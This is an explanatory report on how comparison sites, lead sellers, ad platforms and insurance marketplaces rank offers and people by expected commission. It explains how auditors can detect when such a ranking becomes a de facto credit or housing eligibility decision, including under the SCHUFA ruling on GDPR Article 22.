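# When ranking and recommendation systems decide who gets credit, housing and insurance

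## How loans, homes and insurance reach people through ranking systems

A ranking system puts items in order, and a recommendation system picks out the few items it predicts a person will want or act on. Many people now look for a loan, a home or an insurance policy through comparison sites, lead sellers, advertising platforms and brokers that run such systems. These businesses are intermediaries, which earn money by connecting people with providers. The provider usually pays, so the intermediary has a reason to order offers, or people, by the payment it expects from each, a practice called commission ranking. This can affect which offers a person sees and, in some cases, whether the person gets a loan, a home or a policy at all.

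Suppose a homeowner wants to borrow $40,000 against her house to replace the roof. She does not know which lenders would accept her, so she fills in a form on LendingTree, a large American comparison site. According to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, she enters the type of loan, her preferences and some other data, and consents to calls from lenders and to a soft inquiry, a credit check that does not affect her credit score.

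LendingTree's software then compares her answers, credit profile and location with criteria the lenders set in advance. If her request passes, the software sends it to at most five lenders. Each lender decides whether to make a conditional offer, with terms that hold only if the lender later confirms her details. When she finishes the form, she sees the matched lenders and any conditional offers, and she also gets them by email.

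A borrower pays nothing to submit a loan request through LendingTree. Each lender that receives her request generally pays LendingTree a match fee immediately, so one form can earn the company up to five fees whether or not she borrows. LendingTree tells visitors that this compensation may affect how and where offers appear, including their order, and that the site does not cover every lender. A lender that never received her form has not turned her down, but she does not hear from it and it has no record of her.

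### Loan comparison sites and lead sellers

In the industry, the homeowner's completed form is called a lead, a record of a person who may want a product, which an intermediary sells or passes to providers. A comparison site mostly ranks offers for a borrower to look at. A lead seller chooses which lenders get each borrower's record, and the borrower may never see that choice. Many companies do both.

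In its 2024 circular *Preferencing and steering practices by digital intermediaries*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, described how comparison tools rank products. These tools increasingly use algorithms that weigh many variables, including the product's features, the visitor's characteristics, the likelihood that the lender would approve the visitor, the rate at which people click or complete an application, and what the provider pays or bids. Operators often let providers bid against each other for a good position, and a provider can aim its bid at the kind of customer it wants. Two visitors can therefore see the same products in a different order because a lender will pay more to reach one of them.

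The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, so it is no longer the bureau's policy, but its description of the business still matches what companies publish about themselves. NerdWallet, another American comparison site, says that partner payments, the visitor's credit profile and product availability are among the factors that affect which products it highlights and where. It makes an exception for mortgages and other home lending.

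The CFPB listed fees that lenders pay per click, per application, per offer and per sale. LendingTree earns mostly match fees on home loans. On its other consumer products, it earns a fee for a delivered request, a click or a call, and in some cases a fee when the loan closes. Card issuers generally pay it for each card they approve. A site that earns a fee on delivery is paid before any lender makes a decision. If it is paid only on approval, it earns nothing from applicants the issuer rejects, so it benefits from showing people cards they are likely to get.

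Lead sellers are harder to see from outside. Some have no contact with borrowers and trade in data about them. Others run websites that offer help finding a loan, then collect visitors' details and sell them. Some send each lead to the lender that bids most for leads of that type. Some also underwrite for their lenders, which means judging how risky a borrower is. Visitors to these sellers' websites can reach a loan so quickly that they don't notice the handover. The CFPB's concern was steering, which means directing a person to one product or provider because it benefits the intermediary.

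### Advertising platforms and housing ads

The homeowner went looking for a loan and knew that she was comparing offers. A renter scrolling through a social media feed has not searched for anything, so if an ad for a vacant flat does not reach him, he has no list of results to look through and no form to resubmit.

Two choices determine whether a renter sees a landlord's ad. The landlord or an agent sets a target audience, and the platform then chooses which users in that audience see the ad, a step called ad delivery. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricts the landlord's choice. Its *Discriminatory Practices* policy requires American advertisers of housing or financial products to declare a "Special Ad Category" and use only approved targeting options. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), the company noted that housing advertisers could not target by age, gender or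 ZIP code. When a landlord can't narrow the audience much, the platform does more of the narrowing.

Meta delivers ads through an auction. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that the advertiser names an optimisation goal, such as link clicks or leads, and the platform uses that goal to decide which people get the ad. It combines the bid with the probability that showing the ad will produce the desired result, and the resulting "effective bid" competes in the auction. In effect, this ranks people for the advertiser. A landlord with one ad and one bid may win the space in front of one user and lose it in front of her neighbour, because Meta's model gives the neighbour a lower chance of responding.

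Meta lets advertisers pay for impressions (showings of the ad), clicks or various other actions. They choose the optimisation goal separately. In two of Meta's examples, an advertiser promoting an app pays per impression, but the goal is reach in one and installs in the other. Knowing what a landlord paid for is therefore not enough to know what the delivery system was optimising for.

Limits on targeting do not apply at this stage. In *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), Meta acknowledged that people worry about unfair bias even when advertisers have not targeted ads in a discriminatory way.

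### Insurance comparison sites and brokers

Insurance sites work much like loan sites, though a shopper's inquiry may pass through more businesses before she gets a policy. EverQuote, an American marketplace that makes about nine-tenths of its revenue from car insurance, connects shoppers with around 60 insurers and 6,000 insurance agencies. According to EverQuote's *Form 10-K* for 2025, a shopper can go on to an insurer's website, speak to an insurer or agent by phone, or submit her data and wait for quotes. She pays nothing, and EverQuote sells her inquiry as a referral, in the form of a click, a call or the data she submitted.

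Insurers do much of the sorting in advance. They use EverQuote's online portal to choose which shoppers' referrals to buy, based on a wide range of attributes, and the company advertises referrals that match each insurer's "specific underwriting and profitability requirements". Insurers can also send back data on which shoppers received a quote, which bought a policy and how much each customer is worth over time. EverQuote earns its fee when it makes the referral, but the sales data can still influence which referrals insurers buy next.

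Some insurers subsidise the referrals their agents buy. Other buyers are intermediaries that resell referrals. EverQuote made 87 percent of its 2025 revenue from direct sales to insurers and agents, and the rest from aggregators and media networks that resell what they buy. A shopper who enters her details on one website may therefore get a call from a company that bought them from a reseller.

Insurance is also a large part of the loan comparison business. In 2025, LendingTree earned $712 million of its $1.1 billion revenue from its insurance segment, and one insurer, Progressive, accounted for 27 percent of total revenue.

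An insurance broker plays an older version of the same role, gathering quotes for a client and recommending one. The insurer typically pays the broker a commission when the client buys the policy, and often makes a further payment at renewal. Someone has ordered the broker's list of insurers, whether it comes from memory or from software.

### Filtering, ranking, recommending, pricing and refusing

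People use these words loosely, but they name different operations, and an audit that confuses them quickly goes wrong. One website can perform several of these operations in a second.

| Operation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes options, or people, that fail a fixed condition | A lender serves twelve states, and the site leaves it out for a visitor from a thirteenth |
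| Ranking | Puts the remaining options, or people, in order | A site lists eight loans and places the lender with the highest fee on top |
| Recommending | Singles out one or a few options as suitable | A broker's software marks one home policy as the best match |
| Pricing | Sets the terms for a particular person | An insurer quotes one driver $1,400 a year and another $1,900 |
| Refusing | Declines a person's request | A lender rejects a completed application and tells the applicant |

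Ranking can have the same effect as filtering when the number of options is limited. If a homeowner meets nine lenders' criteria but her form can go to only five, the rule that picks the five also removes the other four. Pricing can also exclude people, since a driver who cannot pay the quoted price is left without cover. A refusal differs in practice because it leaves a record of the applicant, the date and the decision that an auditor can look up.

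The outcome of a ranking is a de facto eligibility decision when the ranking determines whether a person can obtain a product and nobody records a refusal. Most rankings do not go that far. A borrower who finds the cheapest loan in fourth place instead of first may lose money or time but still get a loan. Whether a ranking amounts to an eligibility decision depends partly on its access effect, the change it causes in a person's chance of obtaining the product compared with a stated reference ranking. For example, if borrowers of a certain kind would get a loan 60 times in 100 when a site lists offers by price, and 45 times in 100 when it lists them by commission, the commission ranking has an access effect of minus 15 percentage points relative to the price ranking. The reference ranking is necessary because every ranking places some offers below others.

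### Function creep

Few intermediaries set out to decide who gets credit. Suppose a loan site starts by listing loans in order of interest rate. In its second year, the engineers add a prediction of whether the lender will approve the visitor, to spare people hopeless applications. Later they add the payment the site expects to receive, at first only to break ties and then with more weight. A designer cuts the list from twenty offers to five because long pages work badly on phones. Each change has a reason, and the site looks much the same throughout. By the end, a borrower with a short credit history sees two expensive loans and never learns of the credit union that would have lent to her.

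Writers on technology and law call this kind of change function creep. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops observed that they typically saw no need to define the term, beyond a general sense that a system had gradually grown past what its makers built it for. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he proposed an exact definition: "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

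The imaginary loan site fits each part of the definition. Its proper activity, the job it was there to do, was comparing prices. The change is transformative because the site now determines who will lend to some visitors, which is a different kind of activity. Koops argues that a change that looks linear, one small step after another, is in fact a change of quality. It is imperceptible because no single step looked like a new function. It is contestable for the same reason, since the site became something else before anyone had the chance to argue about it. The definition does not require new data or a new product, and the site acquired neither. In plainer terms, function creep is a gradual, unannounced change in what a data system is used for or does to people.

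If the same site announced that it would now screen applicants for lenders, and rewrote its terms to match, the effect on borrowers could be just as large. But lenders, customers and regulators would know about the change and could object.

Function creep also differs from model decay. A program that predicts loan approvals from data gathered when loans were easier to get will make more mistakes when lenders tighten their standards. Its purpose hasn't changed, so retraining may fix it. Function creep can happen even as accuracy improves. The loan site may predict its own income better every month while it shuts more borrowers out, and a team that monitors only prediction errors would miss the problem.

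An essay from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute that studies the social effects of AI, objects to treating function creep as an exception, as writers like Koops do. It argues that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work, because people can always extend what these systems do. The objection has some force for commission ranking, since operators can change the weights at any time. But it mainly affects how often to expect creep. Anyone who alleges creep in a particular case still has to show what the system did before and what it does now.

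Anyone judging such a case has to work out how to detect the change when the intermediary announced nothing and no lender, landlord or insurer recorded a refusal. They also have to ask whether risk-tier classification, which sorts AI systems into classes of risk and attaches legal duties to each class, would cover a system that entered the market as a harmless comparison tool and later came to determine who gets a loan.

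## Finding out what a ranking system is built to maximise

The best evidence of what a ranking system does now is its objective, the quantity it is set to maximise. A loan site can tell visitors that it helps them compare loans while ordering the offers by expected clicks, funded loans or revenue. Each of these can produce a different list, and a borrower cannot tell from the page which one the site uses.

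### Five things to obtain

An auditor needs the objective, the training label, the payment terms, the minimum payment for display and the list of participating providers. Some of these are public, and others are in contracts or software settings.

Companies are most open about their ranking objectives when they address business customers and recruits. Engine by MoneyLion, which supplies financial offers to other companies' websites and apps, tells those companies that its platform helps them "maximize revenue" and improve their users' experience. NerdWallet uses machine learning and fixed rules to "optimize performance for both users and partners". Credit Karma, which shows its members their credit scores alongside offers for cards and loans, has run a job advert asking for experience with ranking systems that manage competing business and user goals. None of these statements shows how much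 weight each goal gets. An auditor with inside access should ask which measurement decides whether a new version of the ranking replaces the old one. If engineers keep the versions that raise revenue and drop the rest, revenue is the objective in practice, even if the design document lists other goals.

Enforcement cases sometimes make a company's internal tests public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Credit Karma compared two wordings and learned that "pre-approved" drew more clicks than "excellent" odds of approval. According to the complaint, the card companies had not approved the members who were told they were pre-approved. Credit Karma was measuring clicks, and it presented a prediction to its members as a decision. Where no such record exists, an outsider can reasonably start by assuming that a site ranks by expected income, then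 look for evidence against that.

The training label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as a click or a funded loan. Engineering papers are the best public source on which label a system uses. *Modeling the Sequential Dependence among Audience Multi-step Conversions with Multi-task Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Meituan, a Chinese app for local services, chose which users saw banners for its credit cards. The model predicted whether a user would click, apply, get approval and activate the card. Users clicked in 23 percent of the training records and were approved in 1.3 percent. The team still made approval and activation the main labels, because showing banners to users who apply but aren't approved wastes advertising space and computing power. It used clicks and applications only to help the model learn the rarer outcomes. Users of no value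 to the card business could see banners for Meituan's other businesses instead.

If a company publishes nothing about its label, the event that triggers payment is a good clue to it. Moloney's master's thesis, *Applicant ranking in loan comparison* (2026), describes a Finnish platform that earns commission only when a lender pays out a loan. Its central measure is therefore conversion, the share of applicants who end up with a loan.

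Annual reports give payment terms by product. NerdWallet's revenue note for 2025 describes payment per funded loan and per lead for consumer loans, mainly per action for credit cards and mainly per click for insurance. Contracts set the amounts for each lender, and an outsider can sometimes learn about them from the lender. A site paid per click or per lead may still take approval into account. LendingTree warns investors that lenders and insurers expect a certain share of its leads to convert, and may pay less or leave if too few do. Approval can then affect the ranking through the prices lenders offer.

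The minimum payment for display is the hardest item to find from outside. A site with no stated minimum may still leave offers out because it has only one or two places to fill. An auditor can ask a lender for its figures. Engine by MoneyLion's *2nd Look Marketplace (Financial Services Providers)*, a help page for lenders and other sellers, lists the figures each of them receives, including how many offers its software returned and how many the marketplace displayed. The difference is the number of offers that the provider was ready to make but no borrower saw.

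An auditor checking which providers a site lists can start with the site's own disclosures. The Lenders Network, an American loan-referral site, tells visitors that it does not promise to list every lender or to sort offers purely by cost. The auditor can then compare the names on the site with a public register of licensed lenders and ask about any that are missing. The list must date from the day of the borrower's search, because the lenders on a site can change. *Learning How To Borrow in a Fintech World* (Günsberg and Kuhnen, 2026) counted 37 lenders over five years on Sortter, Finland's largest online loan marketplace, but only 15 to 20 on any given day.

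### The commission formula

Suppose a site shows lender A's offer to 1,000 similar people. One in ten clicks, so 100 people reach the lender. The lender approves 80 of them and pays the site $300 for each loan. The site earns $24,000, or $24 for each person who saw the offer. In general:

expected commission = chance of a click × chance of approval given a click × payment

An older US patent, *Systems and methods of ranking a plurality of credit card offers*, describes nearly the same calculation. It combines a click-through rate, a conversion rate and a "bounty" (the finder's fee), and the referrer shows the offer with the highest expected value first. Ad auctions also multiply a bid by a predicted response.

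The middle term covers several steps. On Sortter, applicants picked an offer in 112,360 applications, and the lender paid out in 39 percent of them. Günsberg and Kuhnen attribute 57 percent of the loans that were not paid out to the lender's final rejection and 43 percent to the applicant backing out. For a site that earns its fee on funded loans, the middle term is the chance that the borrower completes all these steps. For a site that earns its fee on clicks, the middle term drops out. The examples below assume that everyone who gets an approval takes the loan.

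Some companies publish their forecasts of approval. Credit Karma compares a member's credit profile with those of members who got the same product, and calls the result Approval Odds. Engine by MoneyLion's *Credit Cards Marketplace* rates the user's chance of approval for each card offer as excellent, good or moderate before the user applies.

A site can also forecast approvals without calculating them separately. Its engineers might train a single model to predict whether each showing of an offer leads to a funded loan. The model's output is the chance of a click multiplied by the chance of approval, and no approval figure appears in the code. But approval varies so much with credit history that the model cannot predict funded loans well without learning that pattern. On Sortter, applications from people with the best credit rating drew at least one offer 53 percent of the time, and those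 from people with the worst rating almost never did. If two people click equally often and the model predicts sixteen times as many funded loans from one as from the other, the difference is a forecast of approval. A company asked whether it predicts approvals could honestly answer no, so it is better to ask how the list changes when a person's credit score falls and nothing else changes.

### Two borrowers on the same site

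Lender A pays the site $300 per funded loan, and lender B pays $100. Firm C pays $60 per click. It sells debt settlement rather than loans. Debt settlement means negotiating with a person's creditors to get them to accept less than she owes. The site hides any offer from which it expects to earn less than $2. Borrower X has good credit, and borrower Y does not.

| | Lender A | Lender B | Firm C |
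|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower X | 0.10 × 0.80 × $300 = $24.00 | 0.10 × 0.70 × $100 = $7.00 | 0.02 × $60 = $1.20 |
| Borrower Y | 0.10 × 0.05 × $300 = $1.50 | 0.10 × 0.02 × $100 = $0.20 | 0.05 × $60 = $3.00 |

Visitor X sees two loans, while visitor Y sees no loans and an advertisement for debt settlement. Neither lender has turned Y down, because neither has heard of Y. The site could tell Y, as LendingTree tells its own visitors, that it "does not make lending decisions", which would be accurate but incomplete.

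If there is also a credit union that would approve Y but pays no commission, its expected value to the site is zero for every borrower, however good the loan, so the site hides it from both X and Y. X loses little, but Y loses a 10 percent chance of a loan if Y would click on the credit union as often as on the other lenders.

Y's list is empty because the site has a $2 minimum and leaves out the credit union, and the second cause has a much larger effect. If the site dropped the minimum and showed A and B, Y's chance of a loan would rise from zero to about 0.7 percent (0.10 × 0.05 plus 0.10 × 0.02). Adding the credit union would raise it to about 10.7 percent. The access effect of the ranking is therefore about minus 0.7 percentage points compared with the same site without a minimum, and about minus 10.7 compared with a list of every willing lender. A company defending the site would likely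 choose the first reference ranking because it makes the effect look smaller.

The $2 minimum also sets a minimum approval chance, which depends on what the lender pays. At a click rate of 0.10, lender A's offer reaches $2 only if the approval chance is at least 6.7 percent ($2 ÷ $30). For lender B, the threshold is 20 percent ($2 ÷ $10). A borrower with a 15 percent chance of approval at both would see A's offer but not B's. If B raised its payment to $300, its threshold would fall to 6.7 percent without any change in its lending standards.

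Payments that grow with the size of the loan would put small borrowers at a disadvantage in the same way. *Yielding Fairness*, a paper from Meta (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026), shows that when a system blocks or passes people according to both expected value and expected loss, it can block whichever of two people has the lower expected value, even if their expected losses are similar.

Real marketplaces have a counterpart to firm C. When Engine by MoneyLion's main lenders return no offers for an applicant, the company sends the details to a second group of providers, which can include debt-relief firms. In the first phase, Engine by MoneyLion displays the highest bid for that person, and in the second phase the highest bid for each type of product. An auditor can look up the main lenders' decisions not to make an offer, but there are no such decisions in Y's case, because the site's own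 forecast stopped the application before it reached a lender.

A loan and a debt-settlement plan are easy to rank in one list by expected commission, since both commissions are in dollars. *Under the Hood*, from the American financial app OnePay, describes another way to compare unlike products. OnePay calibrates each product's relevance scores against what customers later did, then puts the scores on a common scale.

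Sortter sends each application to all its lenders at once and ranks only the offers that come back, so the ranking cannot keep an application from a lender. According to Günsberg and Kuhnen, an offer ranks higher if it is close to the amount requested, has a low interest rate and comes from a lender that has often paid out in the past. That last factor would also suit a platform that earns its commission on payouts, but it reflects the lender's record and doesn't predict whether a particular applicant will be approved.

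### Four routes to a new function

A site like the one in the example can turn from a comparison tool into a gatekeeper in four ways, only one of which requires anyone to edit the ranking software.

The operator can change the label or the objective. Suppose lender A used to pay $25 per click. Its offer was worth $2.50 whether shown to X or Y, and both saw it. When A switches to paying $300 per funded loan and the engineers change the label to match, the offer's value for Y falls to $1.50 and Y no longer sees it. Meituan built this kind of switch into its system. According to Xi and colleagues, new banks usually wanted to issue many cards quickly and mature banks wanted customers who would use them, so a selector gave different banks different objectives.

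Smaller edits can also change what a system ranks by. Tavory and colleagues proved that capping or damping the outcome data before training generally has this effect on their system, and that only a narrow class of linear adjustments always preserves the order. In the example, an engineer might cap payments at $100 to stop a few large fees from dominating the training. That would raise lender A's approval threshold from 6.7 to 20 percent.

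A buyer can also use the output for a new purpose. Moloney's system sorts every applicant on the Finnish platform into one of nine tiers. Five rank people who received offers by their predicted chance of a payout, three group people who received none, and one holds people with a payment default on record. Moloney proposed using the tiers to decide whom to follow up and to judge which advertising channels bring in applicants likely to convert. The quality of the offers predicted payouts much better than the applicant's demographics did, so a low tier often means that the person received a poor offer. If the platform later attached the tier to each lead and a lender stopped quoting for low tiers, people would be denied offers because their earlier offers were poor, even though the model had not changed.

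A borrower whom one comparison site serves badly can go elsewhere as long as lenders also sell directly to consumers or through competing sites, as LendingTree notes its partners do. Y, for example, could walk into the credit union. But if the credit union closed its branches and took applications only through comparison sites, the same list in the same order would determine whether Y could borrow from it. Trying again on the same site is a weaker alternative. Günsberg and Kuhnen found that Sortter's lenders made fewer offers to repeat applicants and charged them higher rates.

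Users or staff can come to rely on the ranking more. On Sortter, the offer in first place is more than twice as likely to become a loan as the offer in second place. Some of that gap exists because the first offer is usually better, so the gap overstates the effect of position. Since November 2021, applicants have been able to let the platform pick the best offer and email them a direct link to it. They chose this in 52 percent of later applications. People on lower incomes generally chose it more often, except those on the very lowest incomes. Günsberg and Kuhnen report that the feature reduced the share of offers people took up, so it did not simply make people follow the ranking.

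How much staff rely on a ranking is harder to see in data. A call centre may use tiers only to decide whom to phone first. If the company then halves the team and staff never reach the lower tiers, the tiers decide who gets a call at all.

### Why retraining does not expose the mistake

The site hid lender A from Y because it forecast a 5 percent chance that A would approve Y. If A then loosens its standards and would approve 20 percent of people like Y, the offer becomes worth 0.10 × 0.20 × $300 = $6, three times the minimum. But people like Y never see the offer, so they don't apply, and the next round of training data contains no approvals from that group.

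The new model's estimate depends on how the engineers treat hidden offers. If they leave them out, the model has no data to correct the old estimate. If they record each one as an offer that was shown but produced no loan, these false failures push the estimate for Y towards zero. An auditor should ask which method the company uses.

*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses the term censoring for the general problem of a system always giving certain people a negative prediction and so never observing their outcomes. In one simulation of repeated lending decisions, the initial training data contained no successful repayments from a group making up 15 percent of the population. The model rejected everyone in that group in every later round, despite retraining.

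The usual accuracy check, the AUC, did not reveal the flaw. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the data the system had collected, the flawed model scored 0.811, slightly better than the 0.795 of a model that started from representative data. On a fair sample of the whole population, the flawed model scored 0.660 and the other 0.756. In another simulation, tightening the approval rule once had a similar effect, and the affected group stayed shut out through every later retraining.

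Poor records can also start the cycle. In a worked example by Chien and colleagues, 70 percent of one group would repay, but the data wrongly show 40 percent of those repayments as failures. The recorded repayment rate is 42 percent, which is below half, so the model rejects the entire group.

Chien and colleagues tested two safeguards. One tells people what they could change to get a different result, and the other approves some people at random. In lending, random approval can leave someone with a debt they cannot repay. A ranking site can run a much less risky experiment by showing some offers at random, because the lender still decides whether to approve the loan.

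The site in the example could show lender A in place of firm C to 1,000 people like Y. If the old forecast is right, about 100 will click, about 5 will get loans, and the site will earn $1,500 instead of the $3,000 that C would have brought in. If A has loosened its standards, about 20 will get loans and the site will earn $6,000.

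## Judging whether a ranking amounts to a decision about a person

Borrower Y, who saw no loans on the site, may walk into a bank the same afternoon and borrow the money, or she may conclude that nobody will lend to her and give up. The site's software did the same thing in both cases. To judge whether its ranking amounted to a decision about her, an assessor has to look at what happens around it, and can do so with a test in three questions:

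1. Can the person reach the product another way?
2. Do people or providers act on the ranking without checking it?
3. Is the loss serious?

The first two questions test whether the ranking settles the outcome, and the third tests whether the outcome matters enough to call it a decision. A ranking is in effect an eligibility decision if the person has no other practical route, everyone acts on the ranking without checking it, and she loses something important. If any of these conditions is not met, the ranking usually isn't an eligibility decision, though the site may still be doing something wrong. For example, steering a borrower to an expensive loan can break the law even if she could easily have found a cheaper one.

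### Working out the access effect

The access effect puts a number on the first question. Suppose a site shows a loan to 1,000 people and 200 of them obtain one. The site then hides the loan from another 1,000 similar people. If 300 of them look elsewhere and succeed at the same rate, 60 get a loan. If 900 look elsewhere, 180 do. In general:

access effect = (share who look elsewhere × success rate elsewhere) − success rate when the site shows the loan

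Compared with a ranking that shows everybody the loan, the access effect is 6 − 20 = −14 percentage points in the first market and 18 − 20 = −2 in the second. People in the first market lose 70 percent of their chance, which is close to the effect of a refusal, and people in the second lose 10 percent.

The weakest assumption here is that people succeed elsewhere at the same rate. A site tends to hide loans from people it expects lenders to reject, and other sites with similar data will often make the same prediction. If half the other sites in the second market also hide the loan, only 450 of the 900 searchers find it and 90 get one. The access effect grows from −2 to −11 points, although people search just as hard. A large number of competitors is therefore weak evidence that people can get the loan elsewhere until someone checks whether those competitors rank people the same way.

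How many people look elsewhere also depends on what they know. A rejected applicant knows that one lender said no, while a person who never saw the offer may assume that none was available. Suppose 600 in 1,000 rejected applicants try another lender, but only 300 in 1,000 of those who saw nothing do. If one in five of those who try gets a loan, the rejected group ends up with 120 loans and the other group with 60, so hiding the offer would do more damage than an open refusal. The assessor should also set a time limit for obtaining the product elsewhere, because a renter who finds a flat four months after she needed one has obtained it only in a loose sense.

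### How far position changes choice

Most rankings move offers up and down without removing any, so their effect depends on how closely people follow the order. Researchers can't measure this from an ordinary list, because the best offers are usually at the top and would attract more buyers in any position. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from a field experiment at the travel site Expedia, in which some users saw hotels in random order and others saw Expedia's usual ranking. Ursu analyzed 4.5 million of the 9.9 million records after removing price errors, among other things.

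Ursu found that a hotel's position in the list affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they bought after clicking. When the order was random, the share of clicks that ended in a purchase was the same all the way down the list. That share rose towards the top only under Expedia's own ranking, which puts the hotels people are likely to want first. Ursu estimated the average effect of position at $1.92, less than earlier studies had estimated without an experiment.

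People check the offers they open, but the ranking largely determines which ones they open. On a loan site, a low position therefore does harm by reducing clicks. If 10 percent of visitors click an offer in first place and 2 percent click it in eighth, and the lender approves half of those who click, moving the offer from first to eighth cuts loans from 5 in 100 visitors to 1 in 100. The assessor then has to find out what the other 4 visitors did instead.

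Hotels may be a poor guide to loans, though. A traveller usually has a dozen similar hotels to choose from and can see their prices and photographs. A borrower cannot see whether a lender would accept her, so she has more reason to trust the site's order. The closest figures for loans, from the Finnish marketplace Sortter, do not separate the effect of position from that of the offer's quality.

Sites sometimes answer that visitors can sort the list themselves. Eisfeld, who has studied hotel rankings on Expedia, notes that most clicks and purchases happen under the default order. A "sort by interest rate" button gives borrowers an alternative to the default order only if they use it, and the site's logs will record whether they do.

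Providers can also follow a list without checking it, especially when the list consists of people. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2023), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, studied how recruiters at a large European company worked through job applicants. Some read the whole list, and others stopped when they had enough candidates who met the minimum requirements. The order doesn't affect who gets picked if a recruiter reads the whole list and judges consistently, but it can if the recruiter stops early. For example, if two applicants are both good enough for a single job, a recruiter who stops early will pick whoever comes first.

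Suppose a lender's call centre has 100 leads, 40 of whom would qualify for a loan, and its staff phone down the list until they have signed ten borrowers. If the ranking does not predict who qualifies, they will stop after about 25 calls. The person in sixtieth place may be as well qualified as the person in sixth, but nobody phones her, and the lender's records contain no decision about her.

Alvarez and colleagues also simulated screeners who tire and judge less consistently as they go. These screeners treated similar candidates differently while still meeting a quota for a protected group, so a check on group totals would have missed the problem. Alvarez and colleagues cite evidence that order affects real graders too. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with a college grading platform, students received different marks for work of the same quality because the default order was alphabetical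 by surname.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered whether a business that only supplies a score can be the one making the decision. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR does not define "decision", so the court had to interpret the word.

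SCHUFA, a German company, gives lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan, based on how people with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions.

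The CJEU applied three conditions, all of which must be met. First, there must be a decision, which the court read broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, it must affect the person significantly. On this condition the court relied on how lenders used the score. The referring German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that where a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

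The phrase "draws strongly" comes from the German court's question, which described how a lender relies on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. The CJEU attached no percentage to it. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a German blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the factual finding about the banks. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* likewise says that the outcome depends mainly on how lenders behave, and that the CJEU left it to the German court to establish whether the score played a determining role in OQ's case. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank but only information at another. A business that sells scores cannot determine from its own software whether they amount to decisions, because that depends on how its customers use them.

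The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as a preparatory step and only the bank's refusal as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain to OQ how its scoring worked. The bank might have to, but it generally does not have the information. The court avoided this by treating the score itself as a decision. Article 22 prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

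If a lender stopped quoting for applicants in the low tiers of Moloney's system, the tier would have almost exactly the same role as SCHUFA's score. A high refusal rate does not by itself show that the lender draws strongly on the tier, since it might have rejected the same people on its own data. If it refuses 95 of every 100 low-tier leads and 93 of 100 similar leads whose tier it cannot see, the tier hardly matters. If it refuses only 40 of 100 when it cannot see the tier, the tier accounts for more than half of the refusals.

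The ruling applies less clearly to a hidden offer, because the site sends the lender no score and the lender receives no application. A company could argue that SCHUFA concerned a score that a bank used to reject someone who had applied. A borrower could reply that the gap in protection that worried the court is even greater here, because nobody makes a later decision that she could challenge. The borrower's argument seems stronger, but the ruling does not settle the question.

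### When a human is involved

Companies often argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person makes the final choice. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this argument in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, the guidelines treat an automated recommendation differently if a human reviews it and takes other factors into account. Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2017), a law firm's summary of the first version, adds that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data.

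Courts have applied similar standards. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case in which four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The call-centre worker who phones down a ranked list would not meet this standard either. She may be free to phone lead number sixty, but if she never gets that far, she has not reviewed anything about that person.

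### When advertising has a significant effect

The third question, whether the loss is serious, also has a counterpart in the guidelines. They accept that targeted advertising often has no significant effect on anyone. It can have one in some circumstances, and Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party publishes guidelines on automated individual decision making* lists the factors that the 2017 version told assessors to weigh:

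- how intrusive the profiling is
- what the person expects and wants
- how the advertisement reaches the person
- any particular vulnerability of the person it targets

The 2017 version gave the example of a person in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for online gambling. She may sign up and, according to another summary on Mondaq, go further into debt. The same reasoning extends easily to advertisements for debt-settlement plans or very expensive loans.

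The example concerns an advertisement that harms the person who sees it. Complaints about rankings are often that a person did not see something useful, and in those cases the second factor matters most. Someone scrolling through a news feed does not expect to see every vacant flat in her city, but someone who has filled in a form asking for a loan does expect to see loans she could get.

A ranking can also affect some people more seriously than others. WilmerHale's *The Article 29 Working Party Releases Draft Guidelines on Profiling* notes that processing with little impact on people generally may significantly affect minority groups or vulnerable adults. An average effect on access can therefore mislead, and an assessor needs the figure for each group. If a ranking lowers access by 1 percentage point for 95 percent of visitors and by 14 points for the other 5 percent, the average drop is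 1.65 points, which looks harmless.

### Whether Article 22 has changed since

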